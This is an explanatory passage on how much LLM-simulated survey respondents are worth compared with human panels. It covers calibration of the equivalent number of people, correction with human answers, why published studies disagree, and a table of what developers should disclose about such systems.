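For a panel of 300, a gain of 2.8% is equivalent to about eight people, a saving that would hardly cover the cost of building the simulator. Gains varied a lot between outcomes, reaching 21% to 23% for questions such as home ownership and marijuana legalisation, while many social and political attitudes remained hard to predict. Gains were usually smaller for estimates of differences between groups with other characteristics held constant.

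The conventional models had the advantage of about 47,000 earlier responses for the opinion survey and over six million for the health survey. When Wei and Zhu limited the training data for self-rated health, a conventional model needed about 1,000 human answers to match GPT-5-mini, which had no training on that outcome. This limited-data test is closer to the situation of a developer with a new kind of request. But self-rated health was among the most predictable outcomes in the study, so the language model's advantage could be much smaller on contested requests.

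### How many people a simulator is worth

The formula above measures how much a simulator adds to a human sample. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) examines how much simulated answers are worth on a question that nobody has asked people.

If a developer treats k simulated answers as though they came from people, the confidence interval narrows around the simulator's average as k grows, and that average may be wrong. In one example, the true share is 40% and the simulator's is 60%. With six or fewer simulated answers, the interval is too wide to be useful, and from about 18 it is so narrow that it excludes the true share.

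To choose k, Huang and colleagues use calibration questions with human answers. For every possible k, they calculate a slightly widened interval for each question and count how often it misses the human average. They pick the largest k for which the miss rate is at most α/2 at every size up to k, where α is the miss rate they will accept. They halve α because the human average comes from a sample. When an interval misses the true value, the sample average falls beyond the true value, farther from the interval, only about half the time, so the count can leave out half of the failures.

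The chosen k is roughly the number of people the simulator is worth. Huang and colleagues compare the simulator to the Mechanical Turk, the eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside, but with k people taking turns to answer. Using more than k simulated answers would make the estimate look more precise than it is. The 200 simulated panelists in the running example seem to give a standard error of 3.5 points on an evenly divided case. If they are worth only ten people, the actual standard error is closer to 16 points.

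Ten is a plausible number, because the average twin answer in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* was about as far off as the average of ten people. The budget of 6,000 judgments allows only six people per case. If the simulator's errors average out to zero over similar cases, a developer could combine its answer with the six people's answers, giving the simulator ten-sixteenths of the weight. The standard error on an evenly divided case would then be 12.5 points, compared with 20.4 for six people alone. With 100 people on the case, adding the simulator would reduce the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.8 points.

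So a simulator that can't predict who will disagree may still help when very few people judge each case, but it biases the estimate for any one case. If the simulator is off by 45 points on a case, the combined estimate would be off by 28 points on average. The value of k also holds only on average, for cases like those in the calibration set, and Huang and colleagues found that it varied widely between models and subjects. Nobody seems to have measured it for contested requests.

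### Why some results look better

In the Baltimore test, the simulated respondents did far better than Wang and colleagues' results would suggest. Their median error in the average answer was 6 points on a 100-point scale, and 14 of the 22 predictions were within 10 points. Two statistical baselines built from the previous year's answers ranked the questions much less accurately, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.19, compared with 0.71 for the simulated respondents.

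Most of the disagreement arises because the two studies tested different things. Bafna and colleagues tested whether a simulator can predict which questions get high answers, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it can predict which people give them. In the earlier example of a corrected batch average, the standard deviation across cases was 25 points for approval and 10 for the simulator's error. That makes R² across cases 1 − 10²/25² = 0.84, so 100 judged cases with the simulator give as precise a batch average as 625 without it. Within each case, the same simulator could have an R² near zero and be no help in correcting for who happened to answer. A loop could therefore save much human effort on batch averages but very little on measuring a single case's verdict share precisely.

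The same distinction applies to a study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. According to an article from QUT, an Australian university, the study found that models such as GPT-4 predict the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. Predicting which experiments produce large effects doesn't require knowing how any particular participant will respond. The article also warns that synthetic respondents are not a direct substitute for people.

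The standard of success also differs. The Pew Research Center's September 2026 study, in which Smith reports poor estimates of the public mood, tested whether AI-generated data can duplicate the results of high-quality polls. This test used simulation alone, the weakest version of the loop, which has to get the level of each answer right. A simulator can rank questions well and still fail that test. Pew's result is good evidence against skipping the human panel, but it doesn't show whether simulated answers are useful once people correct them.

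Subject matter probably explains some of the rest. The Baltimore questions were mostly about everyday local matters such as nearby businesses, travel and opening windows. Each simulated respondent's prompt also included that person's answers to 258 earlier questions. Contested requests are more like national political questions, and there is no comparable record of people's earlier verdicts on them.

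Elections are an easier political target because pollsters cover them heavily. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with polling averages in 14 races. The root mean squared error on the margin between the parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages. An error in the margin is twice the error in a party's share, so in a close race one would expect errors about this large from random samples of 145 and 245 people. Verasight sells human surveys, but its figures still make the synthetic data look fairly good here. They also show that human data can be much less accurate than its sample size suggests, so a replay test shouldn't treat the human panel as free of bias.

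### What to disclose

A claim about savings should include enough detail for readers to work out what the loop replaced. Wei and Zhu suggest reporting the human-only estimate next to the corrected one, so that readers can see what the simulator contributed. Chen and colleagues' benchmark framework includes separate measures of individual and aggregate accuracy, comparisons with simple baselines, distortions between groups, and the rate of invalid outputs. Reports on a loop that refers cases to people need a few more items, which the table fills in for the invented example.

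| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| The target, fixed in advance | The majority verdict of US adults on each of 1,000 requests |
| Where the labels came from | The human panel for 140 cases, the simulator for 860 |
| All human work | 6,000 judgments, half of them for referred cases |
| Results of the rivals | 152 wrong majorities, against 188 for people alone and 179 for random referral |
| What the audit could detect | An even split behind a confident prediction, but only about a third of cases with 80% approval |
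| The simulator | Model version, prompts, sources of the personas, and the share of unusable answers |
| Exceptions | Which cases went to people whatever the confidence, and who decided |

The developer should also say who chose the test cases, because a simulator can look good on a convenient selection. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* used questions submitted by researchers from across the polling and market research community. Verasight put these questions to 2,000 US adults and a matched synthetic sample. The synthetic sample failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions. A developer could likewise ask outside groups, including critics, to supply some of the contested requests.

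Publishing the individual human verdicts, with personal details removed, would let other people rerun the replay with their own referral rules. But published verdicts can end up in the training data of later models, which would then look better on the same test. The developer should publish part of the archive and keep the rest private for testing the next simulator.
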